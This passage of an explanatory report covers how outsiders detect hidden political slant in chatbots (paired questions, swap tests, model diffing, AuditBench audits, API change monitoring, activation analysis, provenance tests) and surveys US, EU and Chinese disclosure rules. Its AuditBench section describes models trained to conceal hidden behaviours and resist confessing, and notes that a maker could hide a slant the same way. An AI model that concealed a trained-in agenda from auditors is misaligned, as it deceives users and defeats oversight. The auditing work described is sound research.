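A warning can weaken a slanted chatbot's influence, but only if somebody has noticed the slant. Gab advertises Arya's politics, but another maker could call a slanted chatbot neutral, and outsiders would then have to detect the slant themselves. How they could do so depends mainly on whether they can only read the chatbot's answers or can also download its parameters.

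### Comparing answers

If testers know which base model a chatbot was built on, they can ask both the same questions. The two share whatever slant the base model already had, so a consistent difference between their answers must come from something the chatbot's maker changed.

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells it as a neutral guide to economic policy. A tester asks both models 200 questions, such as whether the minimum wage should rise. A grader who doesn't know which model wrote which answer marks the ones that favour the free-market side. These are the made-up results:

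| | Base model favours free market | Base model doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot favours free market** | 44 questions | 40 questions |
| **Chatbot doesn't** | 16 questions | 100 questions |

The chatbot favours the free market in 84 of 200 answers (42 percent) and the base model in 60 (30 percent), a difference of 12 percentage points. The standard error measures how much this difference would typically vary by chance from one set of 200 questions to another. It depends mostly on the 56 questions where the models disagree, which include 40 where only the chatbot favours the free market and 16 where only the base model does. It is √(40 + 16 − 24²/200) ÷ 200, or about 3.6 points. The 95 percent range extends about two standard errors either way, from 5 to 19 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 25 questions and the same proportions, the range would run from −8 to 32 points,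 and the tester couldn't tell whether there was a slant.

This calculation accounts only for chance in the tester's choice of questions. If the grader mistakes blunt writing for free-market opinion, asking more questions won't correct the error. The models may also guess differently about what the tester wants to hear. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* checks for this by asking a model which answer it thinks the user wants before asking for its own.

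A small sample can be badly misleading. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested 46 models on politically sensitive questions about China, each paired with a similar question about another country, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. With eight pairs, Moonshot's Kimi K2 censored the Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than the others. With 32 pairs, the gap was 9 points. Baidu's Ernie appeared to censor the Western subjects more, by 50 points, with eight pairs, but censored the Chinese ones more, by 74 points, with 32. With eight questions, a single changed answer moves the result by 12.5 points.

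Frank's pairs are an example of a swap test, which doesn't require a base model. The tester changes the country, party or religion in a question and keeps everything else as similar as possible. No two massacres are exactly alike, so some difference in the answers may be justified. As a check, Frank gave all 64 questions to a Google model, which answered every one neutrally.

Swapping parties is easier, because a tester can ask for the same essay in favour of each party's health policy. Anthropic used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Judging whether two essays are equally good is harder. In a similar test, human graders agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed 92 percent of the time, though the two models may share biases.

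The most tightly controlled swap test keeps the text the same and changes only its supposed author. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and health topics, and varied the nationality of each statement's supposed author. Across 192,000 ratings, the attribution systematically changed the models' judgments. Because the words were identical, the difference can't come from the quality of the argument. A similar test could show whether a chatbot rates a claim as more credible when it is attributed to a bishop than to an imam.

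Comparing languages is another option when the base model is unknown. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points far more in Chinese than in English. But a gap between languages doesn't prove that anyone intended it. Microsoft's Phi-4, which Frank included as a Western comparison, refused about a fifth of his questions about China when they were asked in Chinese but none in English. Phi-4 refused only provocatively worded questions, whereas some Chinese models refused even "What happened at Tiananmen Square?" Varying the tone of a question can therefore help to separate general caution from political censorship.

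Counting refusals isn't enough to detect a slant. On Frank's 16 Chinese-language questions, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B refused a quarter, and two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none. An AI judge rated how closely the answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, from 1 to 5, and the newer models averaged 5. The exact scores are uncertain because they come from a single AI judge, and Frank found that such judges report political evasion two to three times as often as people do.

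### Searching for a slant nobody suspects

All these tests require the tester to guess the subject of the slant. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid this. The researchers gave two models the same 1,000 ordinary requests from real users. Another model described how each pair of answers differed, grouped the descriptions and turned them into general claims. The researchers then checked those claims on 500 new requests.

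The method detected that fine-tuning had made one model give risky and harmful advice, even though this showed up in only 3.4 percent of the new answer pairs. It failed on a model whose fine-tuning made it assume that its user was a woman, because the model almost never revealed the assumption in its answers. A political slant could go undetected for the same reason if few of the 1,000 requests concern politics. A tester looking for a political slant should use political questions, even without knowing which issue the slant concerns.

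In a harder test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to it. Some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others were sceptical of AI regulation when a user brought up specific laws. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

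With ordinary conversation, the investigator's guesses included the right answer in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58 percent by having the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the usual chat format, where its output revealed more. Another tool supplied the first words of the model's reply. On one of the models that opposed AI regulation, this raised the investigator's successes from 1 to 15 out of 16 attempts.

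These rates overstate the investigator's success, because an investigator with ten guesses and one right answer still doesn't know which guess is right. The best tools also need more access than an ordinary chat window gives, so they would work on a downloaded copy of Enoch but probably not on a chatbot that's available only as an app. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The hardest models to investigate were trained on sample conversations and then given training that penalised confessions. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded with these models only 22 percent of the time. Partisan chatbots are also usually fine-tuned on sample conversations, so a maker who wanted to hide a slant could train one in much the same way.

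### Watching for silent changes

A chatbot that passes a test in March may have different instructions by June. Repeating the full set of political questions every hour would be expensive, but a cheaper method can show when to repeat them.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" every hour and asked for a reply of one word fragment. Some services report the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely fragments. These probabilities vary from hour to hour, but almost any change to the model shifts their averages. The researchers compared each day's averages with the next day's and flagged a change when the difference was far outside the normal range. At GPT-4.1's prices, this monitoring costs about 14 cents a year.

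Over four months, they monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected changes, one of them in Grok 4. They asked several providers about the earlier suspected changes. xAI and one other company didn't reply, and two others said they couldn't share details. Without confirmation, some of the 37 could be false alarms.

Only 23 percent of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter reported probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It uses short inputs for which two possible next fragments are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes answers with one and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. The team applied the method to 131 services, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only methods.

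Neither method can distinguish a political change from a new graphics card. After an alarm, the tester can ask the political questions again and compare the answers with earlier ones. Those earlier answers must already be saved, because companies withdraw old versions. The tester also has to monitor the right product. Grok's incidents in 2025 involved the system prompt on X, and a monitor connected to xAI's service for developers could have missed them. A monitor that sends the letter "x" as its prompt could also miss a change to a chatbot's document library, since that prompt is unlikely to retrieve an article on immigration.

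### Looking inside an open-weight model

A tester who has a model's parameters can examine its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared a fine-tuned model with its original by running 10,000 unrelated web texts through both and averaging the difference in activity over the first five fragments of each text. The researchers then translated this difference into words, which included "stocks" and "investments" for a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Amplifying the difference inside the fine-tuned model made it write text resembling its training examples.

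They gave these results to an AI investigator and asked it to work out what 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. It got at least the general subject right for 91 percent of them. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39 percent, despite asking ten times as many questions. The subjects ranged from cake baking to abortion in Kansas, but none of the fine-tuning was meant to give a model a party's outlook.

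Mixing ordinary text into the training set seriously weakens this method. Adding an amount equal to a tenth of the set greatly reduced the traces, and when the added text equaled the whole set, the investigators generally failed. Graham and colleagues' experiment showed that mixing in ordinary text doesn't necessarily remove the slant. Broad training, like the kind that turns a raw model into a chatbot, left little or no trace even without added text. So the method might catch a small maker who fine-tuned a model on a few hundred answers about economics, but it would be much less likely to work on Enoch if Enoch's training material is as large and varied as Adams says.

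The *AuditBench* results seem to conflict with this, because tools that examined a model's internals did worse than the best tools that used only its answers. But the internal tools examined the fine-tuned model alone, without subtracting the original model's activity. In addition, half of the sample conversations in the *AuditBench* training were ordinary, which would have weakened any trace.

Subtraction doesn't work for two unrelated models because their internal activity is organised differently. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared a Chinese model, Qwen3 8B, with an American one, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a program to break down both models' activity into recurring patterns, called features, some shared and some reserved for one model. In Qwen they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and in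 Llama they found one for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great.

The researchers turned the features up and down to check that they affected the answers. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote propaganda when the Party feature was turned up and gave a more truthful answer when the feature was turned down. Turning up the American feature made Llama replace a balanced answer with a claim of American superiority. Each feature had almost no effect when the researchers transferred it to the other model.

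This is good evidence that the features influence political answers, but the search wasn't fully open-ended, because earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political features. Most of the features that the program assigned to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between runs. The Party feature appeared in all five, the American one in four, and narrower features, on subjects such as Taiwan's status, in only two or three. In early trials the method worked poorly for comparing a fine-tuned model with its own base model, which is the comparison a tester would most want for a partisan chatbot.

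A model's ability to recognise a political subject is not evidence of slant. Frank trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a question was politically sensitive in China. In all nine models, the probes classified every training question correctly. But a probe still scored 100 percent when he shuffled the labels at random, because it had thousands of numbers to draw on and only 48 questions to classify. A better test, using a subject left out of the probe's training, showed that the models do recognise sensitive subjects in general. Yi, a Chinese model that refused none of the English questions, recognises them too.

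Frank also tried removing the pattern of activity linked to sensitive subjects. He concludes that this eliminated censorship in three of four models, but his figures show a smaller effect. In the sample that people graded, the number of accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 out of 32, and evasive ones fell from six to four. The fourth model, Qwen3 8B, began confusing Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. An auditor who switches off a suspected slant this way can't assume that the new answer reflects the information stored in the model.

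### Identifying the base model

Many of these comparisons need the base model, which makers don't always name. A model's page on Hugging Face has fields for its base model and training data, but the uploader fills them in and can leave them blank. A chatbot that exists only as an app has no such page. Even a well-known company can be criticised for its choice of base model, as Cursor was in March 2026 for building its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*).

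Several tests can help to identify an undeclared base model:

- **Similar answers.** Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, check whether a suspect model's output resembles a candidate's more than unrelated models' output does. In trials on more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the matches they reported were correct, and they found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. The largest had four billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial chatbot is likely to have.
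- **Training order.** A model remembers the last texts in its training slightly better than the first. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) looks for the same pattern in the suspect's output. The tester needs the original model's training texts in order, which outsiders have only for fully open models.
- **Fingerprint questions.** *Stemma* (2026) uses the candidate's internal scores for possible next fragments to design questions, then needs only text replies from the suspect. It assumes that nobody has altered the suspect to recognise such questions, and a maker with something to hide might do exactly that.

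A tester who knows the base model can compare it with the new one, but can't assume that the new one inherited its slant. The AI company CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused sensitive questions about China or gave flattering answers. Albergotti reports that on 152 matched pairs of questions, the new model didn't inherit the censorship. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while CTGT's said the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". The test covered only one pair of models, and CTGT sells custom models made with the same technique, though it says it doesn't use Chinese models to make them. Abeja's Qwen-based model kept some of China's official line, perhaps because Abeja built on Qwen itself, whereas CTGT used only DeepSeek's answers.

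### Hidden instructions and intent

Inspecting a model's parameters can't reveal a slant that comes from a system prompt, a filtered library or an output filter. But a tester can count the outlets that a chatbot cites, which would expose a filtered library like Truth Search's without access to it. Output filters are harder to identify. Several of Alibaba's hosted Qwen models returned so many errors that Frank couldn't score them. He suspects extra filtering, but an unreliable connection could cause the same errors.

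Even a clear difference from the base model doesn't show that the maker intended it. In the made-up example, the company might have chosen free-market answers deliberately, or it might have fine-tuned the model on economics textbooks to make it better informed. Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether the features they found came from deliberate training or from the data.

A tester with the training examples could fine-tune the base model again without the political ones and see whether the shift disappears, but usually only the maker has those examples.

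## Disclosure rules and the case for and against them

Outsiders can often show that a chatbot is slanted, but the proof that its maker intended the slant is usually in files that only the maker has. A law could require the maker to disclose them. As of December 2026, none of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or China requires a company to tell the public what political or religious outlook it has given a chatbot. The US government can ask its own suppliers for similar information. Chinese rules require companies to give a chatbot an outlook, while the EU requires them only to disclose that it is a machine.

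### What the US government asks its suppliers

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that binds federal agencies and, through their contracts, the companies that sell them language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives agencies instructions for applying it. Vought runs the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office.

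The order has two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user". The exception for accessible judgments works like a disclosure rule, because a supplier could apparently keep a slant that users can easily see. However, it's hard to reconcile a visibly conservative model with the requirement that models be nonpartisan.

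Every agency that buys a language model must request four things from the seller:

- a policy on acceptable use
- summary documents about the model, its data or the whole system
- guidance for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

None of these has to mention politics. An agency can also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of the seller's own bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made. It can ask about training done abroad and changes made to comply with a foreign government's regulations. Together, these questions cover most of the places where a maker can introduce a slant.

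But the second set of questions is optional, and the answers go to the agency, not the public. Vought also advises agencies to avoid demanding a model's parameters. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo is in force until 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

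Agencies have begun to apply the policy. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) made a contract clause mandatory from 8 May. The department can terminate a contract if the supplier breaks the principles, and its guidance mentions independent tests with paired prompts and checks for drift over time. For now, the department exempts the contracts under which outside organisations run most of its laboratories, because it hasn't decided how the policy should apply to research.

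The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed its own clause in March 2026 and revised it in June. The revision dropped a reference to "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* reports that the clause would let the government test a supplier's model at any time and suspend its use. It would also bar suppliers from using components from companies controlled by adversary governments. No final version appears to have followed.

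The revised clause would forbid suppliers to "intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments". The passage quoted in *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) has no exception for judgments the user can see. Under that wording, disclosing a partisan bias would no longer help a supplier.

These rules don't apply to Arya or Enoch unless an agency buys them. They probably apply to the chatbot on America.gov if an agency bought the Gemini and Grok models behind it, and Vought notes that agencies may want extra documentation for models the public uses. The rules make companies accountable to the government, but nothing in the memo would have required the government to tell anyone if an official had instructed the chatbot to stop discussing the 2020 election.

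### Slant as consumer deception

A second federal proposal would reach chatbots sold to the public. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that the order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. That could eventually produce a general rule.

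On 1 July 2026, the FTC's two commissioners approved a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They reason that AI companies market their products as giving the best answer they can and that customers believe this, so a company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal is misleading its customers. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* points out that this extends the usual idea of deception from what a company says about its product to how it designs the product.

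A company could avoid liability by disclosing its other goals. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that the disclosure would have to be repeated, clear and conspicuous. Comments on the draft policy closed on 31 July, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version. Even a final policy would only state how the agency interprets existing law.

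The draft's principle applies to any ideology, but its examples are mostly left-wing, such as a company pursuing "equity" or correcting "historical injustices". The FTC also singles out Colorado's AI Act, which it says appears to coerce companies into advancing the state's ideological objectives. Colorado has since revised that law, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The privacy group EPIC (2026) says it is false to suggest that a company could deceive consumers by complying with a state AI law.

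The makers of openly partisan chatbots would have the least to fear. Gab tells customers that Arya is on the right, so it has already disclosed most of what the FTC wants to know, though perhaps not that Arya had instructions about the Holocaust. xAI has more to fear, because the marketing claims that the FTC quotes include its description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and a regulator could argue that Grok's instructions of July 2025 contradicted that description. xAI could answer that it had published those instructions, but someone reading Grok's replies on X would have had to look for them on a site for programmers.

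State officials have tried similar arguments. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He treated the ranking as possible consumer deception, but it's hard to see how a court could decide which ranking was correct.

### The constitutional objection

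The First Amendment is the main obstacle to all such rules in the United States. The government has wide power over commercial speech, which essentially means offers to sell something, but much less over other speech. Szóka and colleagues, of the think tank TechFreedom, argue that a chatbot's answer to a question about immigration is its developer's speech and is not commercial. They add that to decide whether the answer breaks a promise of accuracy, the FTC would first have to decide what an accurate answer is.

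Critics of the draft rely heavily on a 2024 Supreme Court decision about a Texas law meant to stop social media companies from disfavouring conservative posts. The court wrote that it isn't the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". The digital rights group EFF (2026) also says the FTC would end up judging what is accurate. It adds that the draft is so vague that officials could pressure AI companies informally without bringing a case.

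The Supreme Court has allowed governments to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements about commercial products, but in 2018 it refused to extend this to notices about abortion. Szóka and colleagues argue that political bias in AI is just as controversial, so a required label would face the same objection. They also say the FTC's disclaimer would make a company disparage its own product by saying it isn't built to give the best answer, even if the company sincerely believes its choices make the answers better.

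Their reading of the law isn't settled, because it depends on treating a model's answers as the developer's speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept, at an early stage of a lawsuit, that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. A disclosure rule could also avoid the word "biased" and require factual statements, such as "This chatbot runs on DeepSeek V3" or "its standing instructions mention vaccines", which a company would find harder to call controversial.

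The FTC has little evidence of what consumers expect, as Szóka and colleagues show. The agency says that people accept answers without checking them more than 90 percent of the time. Its source is a magazine article about an Anthropic report, in which users checked facts in 8.7 percent of conversations with Claude. People may skip checking because they are busy or don't much care, so the figure is weak evidence that they think the answers are neutral.

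ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that the FTC misunderstands how developers build models and what "accurate" means. Choosing data and rewarding preferred answers are ordinary parts of training, so a regulator has no unsteered version to compare the product with. On the other side, FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that people now depend on AI for financial, legal and medical information, so its integrity is a matter of consumer protection. That argument seems right for questions about drug doses, but it helps less with questions about the minimum wage, on which economists disagree.

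### Whether a court could test "conservative" or "Christian"

If Gab sold a "conservative" chatbot that turned out to be liberal, a customer might feel cheated. The Washington Post's results for Arya make this scenario more plausible. But consumer law has generally avoided such claims. In 2004 the activist group MoveOn.org asked the FTC to investigate whether Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive. The chairman, Timothy Muris, declined, saying there was "no way to evaluate this petition without evaluating the content of the news".

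Courts also disregard puffery, which is vague boasting that no customer takes as a measurable fact. When the conservative media company PragerU sued YouTube over the treatment of PragerU's videos, a federal appeals court ruled that YouTube's statements about free speech were puffery. Encyclopedias have made bolder promises than chatbots do. The 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana* promised to be free of political or religious "bias of any kind".

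The law does apply to claims that someone can check. Szóka and colleagues describe a case against Agora Financial, which sold a book about treating diabetes. The court wouldn't judge the book's medical theories, but it found that the FTC could challenge two statements in the advertising. Agora claimed that the method had nothing to do with changing your diet, though part of the book was about doing so. It also claimed that science had proven the method could reverse diabetes in 28 days, though no test had shown this.

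By that standard, "conservative" is almost certainly too vague. "Christian" is worse, because a court would have to choose between churches. American courts faced this problem with kosher food. New York defined "kosher" by Orthodox Jewish rules, and a federal appeals court struck the law down in 2002 because it entangled the state in a religious dispute. The state then passed a law that required sellers to say who had certified the food as kosher but didn't define the word. The same court upheld that law in 2012.

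A similar approach could work for religious chatbots. Longbeard says that Magisterium AI draws on more than 28,000 documents, and anyone with access to the library could count them. The maker of Bible Chat could name the pastors who reviewed its answers on suicide. If the maker of a Jesus chatbot advertised that its model was trained only on the Bible, an expert could show that the claim was false without taking a position on theology.

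### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI in the EU, wherever they are based. Since February 2025 it has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that manipulated sick people into refusing treatment might fall under this ban, but one with an undisclosed preference for lower taxes would be unlikely to.

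Since August 2026, makers have also had to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless it's obvious. Arya and Magisterium AI meet that requirement without disclosing their outlooks. It is less clear whether Text With Jesus meets it, because the app discloses that it uses AI but its Jesus character can deny being a bot.

Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have also had to publish a summary of their training data, including the websites they used most. They have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on sale. DeepSeek's list might include Chinese state media sites, but it would miss most of the state-scripted text that Waight and colleagues found, because that text was on other sites.

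Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. That probably excludes Enoch and most other small purpose-built models. The EU's voluntary code of practice helps makers of general-purpose models show that they comply. Signatories with the most capable models also agree to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", but they don't have to publish a political profile. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

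The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, which brings stricter duties. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Kremidas-Courtney argues that a chatbot like Adams's Neo could avoid the category if its maker claimed a neutral or educational purpose. He wants regulators to classify chatbots by what they do and what they were trained on, with audits and checks on their origins.

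The Digital Services Act, one of two other European laws that cover parts of the problem, makes the largest online platforms assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, so it covers Grok as a feature of X. Agence Europe's *European Commission takes very seriously sexual deepfakes of minors* reports that the Commission said in November 2025 it had contacted X about Grok's antisemitic output. A spokesman later cited a €120 million fine on X as a sign that the law has force, although the fine concerned matters such as verification badges and advertising records, not Grok.

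Gab's own site is far too small to have these duties, but X, where Arya also posts replies, does have them. It's less clear how the law treats a chatbot with its own app. Part of the difficulty, according to AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search*, is that a platform can take down a user's post after a complaint, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its maker has to prevent harmful answers in advance.

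The EU's political advertising rules, which have applied in full since October 2025, require a label that names who paid for an advertisement. A party that built a chatbot for its election campaign might well need such a label. The rules don't fit a company like Gab, which sells a partisan product all year and isn't running for office.

### China's hidden criteria

China regulates a model's outlook directly. CEIAS reports that a national standard that took effect in November 2025 lists violations of core socialist values as a main safety risk, alongside discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and unreliable service. A company must satisfy the regulator before launching a model, so the government learns a good deal about how the model handles politics.

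Users learn much less. The keyword lists are secret, and so are the questions companies use to show that their models don't refuse too often. Since September 2025 China has required services to label AI-generated content, but readers can't learn from the label that the text follows official limits. Anyone can find out that the rules exist, which is more than outsiders know about Uncensored AI, but users can't find out how DeepSeek applied them to a particular answer.

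### What companies publish by choice

Some of the most useful disclosures have been voluntary. xAI puts Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can see every change. That let Willison quote xAI's July 2025 corrections word for word and note that the company later added three words to one of them. It also made the New York Times analysis possible.

A published prompt doesn't show how the model was trained, though, and users have to trust that the company has published the whole prompt. The researchers who tested Grok before the midterms saw extra instructions that were normally invisible.

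OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. These descriptions help readers tell a deliberate slant from an accident, because an answer that breaks a company's own rules probably wasn't what the company wanted. A similar document for Arya would be interesting, but Torba has already described his aims more bluntly than any regulator would require.

Model-sharing sites and app stores require less disclosure. Hugging Face doesn't even require uploaders to name the base model. Apple's rules for apps forbid "inaccurate or misleading quotations of religious texts", which could apply to a Bible chatbot that invents verses, but they don't require the chatbot's maker to name the denomination behind its advice.

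The table compares what four chatbots would have to reveal, or would reveal if their makers copied xAI.

| | Sale to a US agency | FTC draft | EU AI Act | Published system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arya | Its instructions, if the agency asked | Little beyond the politics Gab advertises | That it is an AI | Any instructions on the Holocaust and vaccines |
| Enoch | Perhaps nothing, if its licence is open-source | Little beyond what Adams advertises | That it is an AI | Little, if its slant comes from training |
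| Magisterium AI | Its prompt and filters, if the agency asked | Little, since it is openly Catholic | That it is an AI | How it must use its library |
| DeepSeek | Changes made to satisfy Chinese law, if the agency asked | That it puts official limits ahead of accuracy | A summary of its training data | Little about censorship from training |

The purchasing rules would reveal most about DeepSeek, but Vought doesn't require agencies to apply them to models they get under a free open-source licence. He tells agencies to check such models before use, but an agency could still download DeepSeek's model without asking the company for any information. The General Services Administration's draft would close much of this gap for contractors by banning the model. That would protect the government, but it wouldn't tell anyone else more about the model.

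### Whether governments should step in

Opponents of regulation think users can look after themselves. Szóka and colleagues point out that nobody is locked into one chatbot, and that anyone can ask several the same question and compare the answers. They quote Ronald Reagan, who in 1987 vetoed a bill to write into law the Fairness Doctrine, a regulator's rule that made broadcasters cover public issues even-handedly. Reagan argued that competition was a better remedy for a biased press than regulation. On this view, Arya and Magisterium AI add to the marketplace, and a conservative who thinks ChatGPT is liberal should be free to build something else.

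This argument is persuasive for chatbots with a declared outlook. Partisan newspapers are legal, and few people want a regulator to approve them. The argument is weaker for a hidden slant, because people compare answers only if they suspect one, and many participants in the University of Washington experiment didn't. There is also less competition than you might expect from the number of apps. Text With Jesus uses ChatGPT and Ansari runs on Gemini, and when apps are built on other companies' models, products with different labels can share the same underlying views.

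Brookings opposes both partisan chatbots and government demands for "neutrality", because it expects both to divide an already polarised public further. It would rather have companies diversify the people who rate answers, label answers that aren't neutral and agree on a test of political bias that outsiders can run. So far, usage figures show little sign of this division, since Republicans use chatbots about as much as Democrats do and Gab's chatbot has a tiny audience. That could change if a large company built a partisan product.

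National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective societal risks* identifies a difficulty with regulating AI by the harm it does. EU market law focuses on unsafe products and injured customers, but AI can influence a society through many small, lawful effects. A chatbot that nudges each user's opinion slightly may injure nobody in particular. This also makes the harm hard to prove, and the eight-week experiment with a hidden slant is a reason not to assume that small nudges add up.

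Besides labels, Kremidas-Courtney wants chatbots like Neo to show users other points of view, disclose their ideological bias and slow down automated persuasion. Such rules would be almost impossible to enforce on a model that people run on their own phones. They would also require an official to decide which training data counts as disinformation. That may be easy for some of Adams's vaccine claims, but the same power would let a less careful government treat a church's or an opposition party's chatbot as high-risk.

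An openly partisan chatbot probably needs no regulation beyond the laws on fraud, defamation and health claims that already apply to its maker. Most of Gab's customers already know what a label would disclose. Warnings do reduce persuasion, but the people who most need one about Arya or Uncensored AI may be those who see an answer in a screenshot, without the chatbot's label.

The case for disclosure is stronger when the user has no reason to expect a slant. For example, a Malaysian who asks NurAI about Islam didn't choose to get a Chinese account of Taiwan. A modest rule could require companies to name the base model, publish any standing instructions on political or religious subjects, and record when they change them. The regulator wouldn't have to define neutrality. A company could still lie or hide a slant in the training data, and the regulator would need the tests that outside researchers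 use to detect either.
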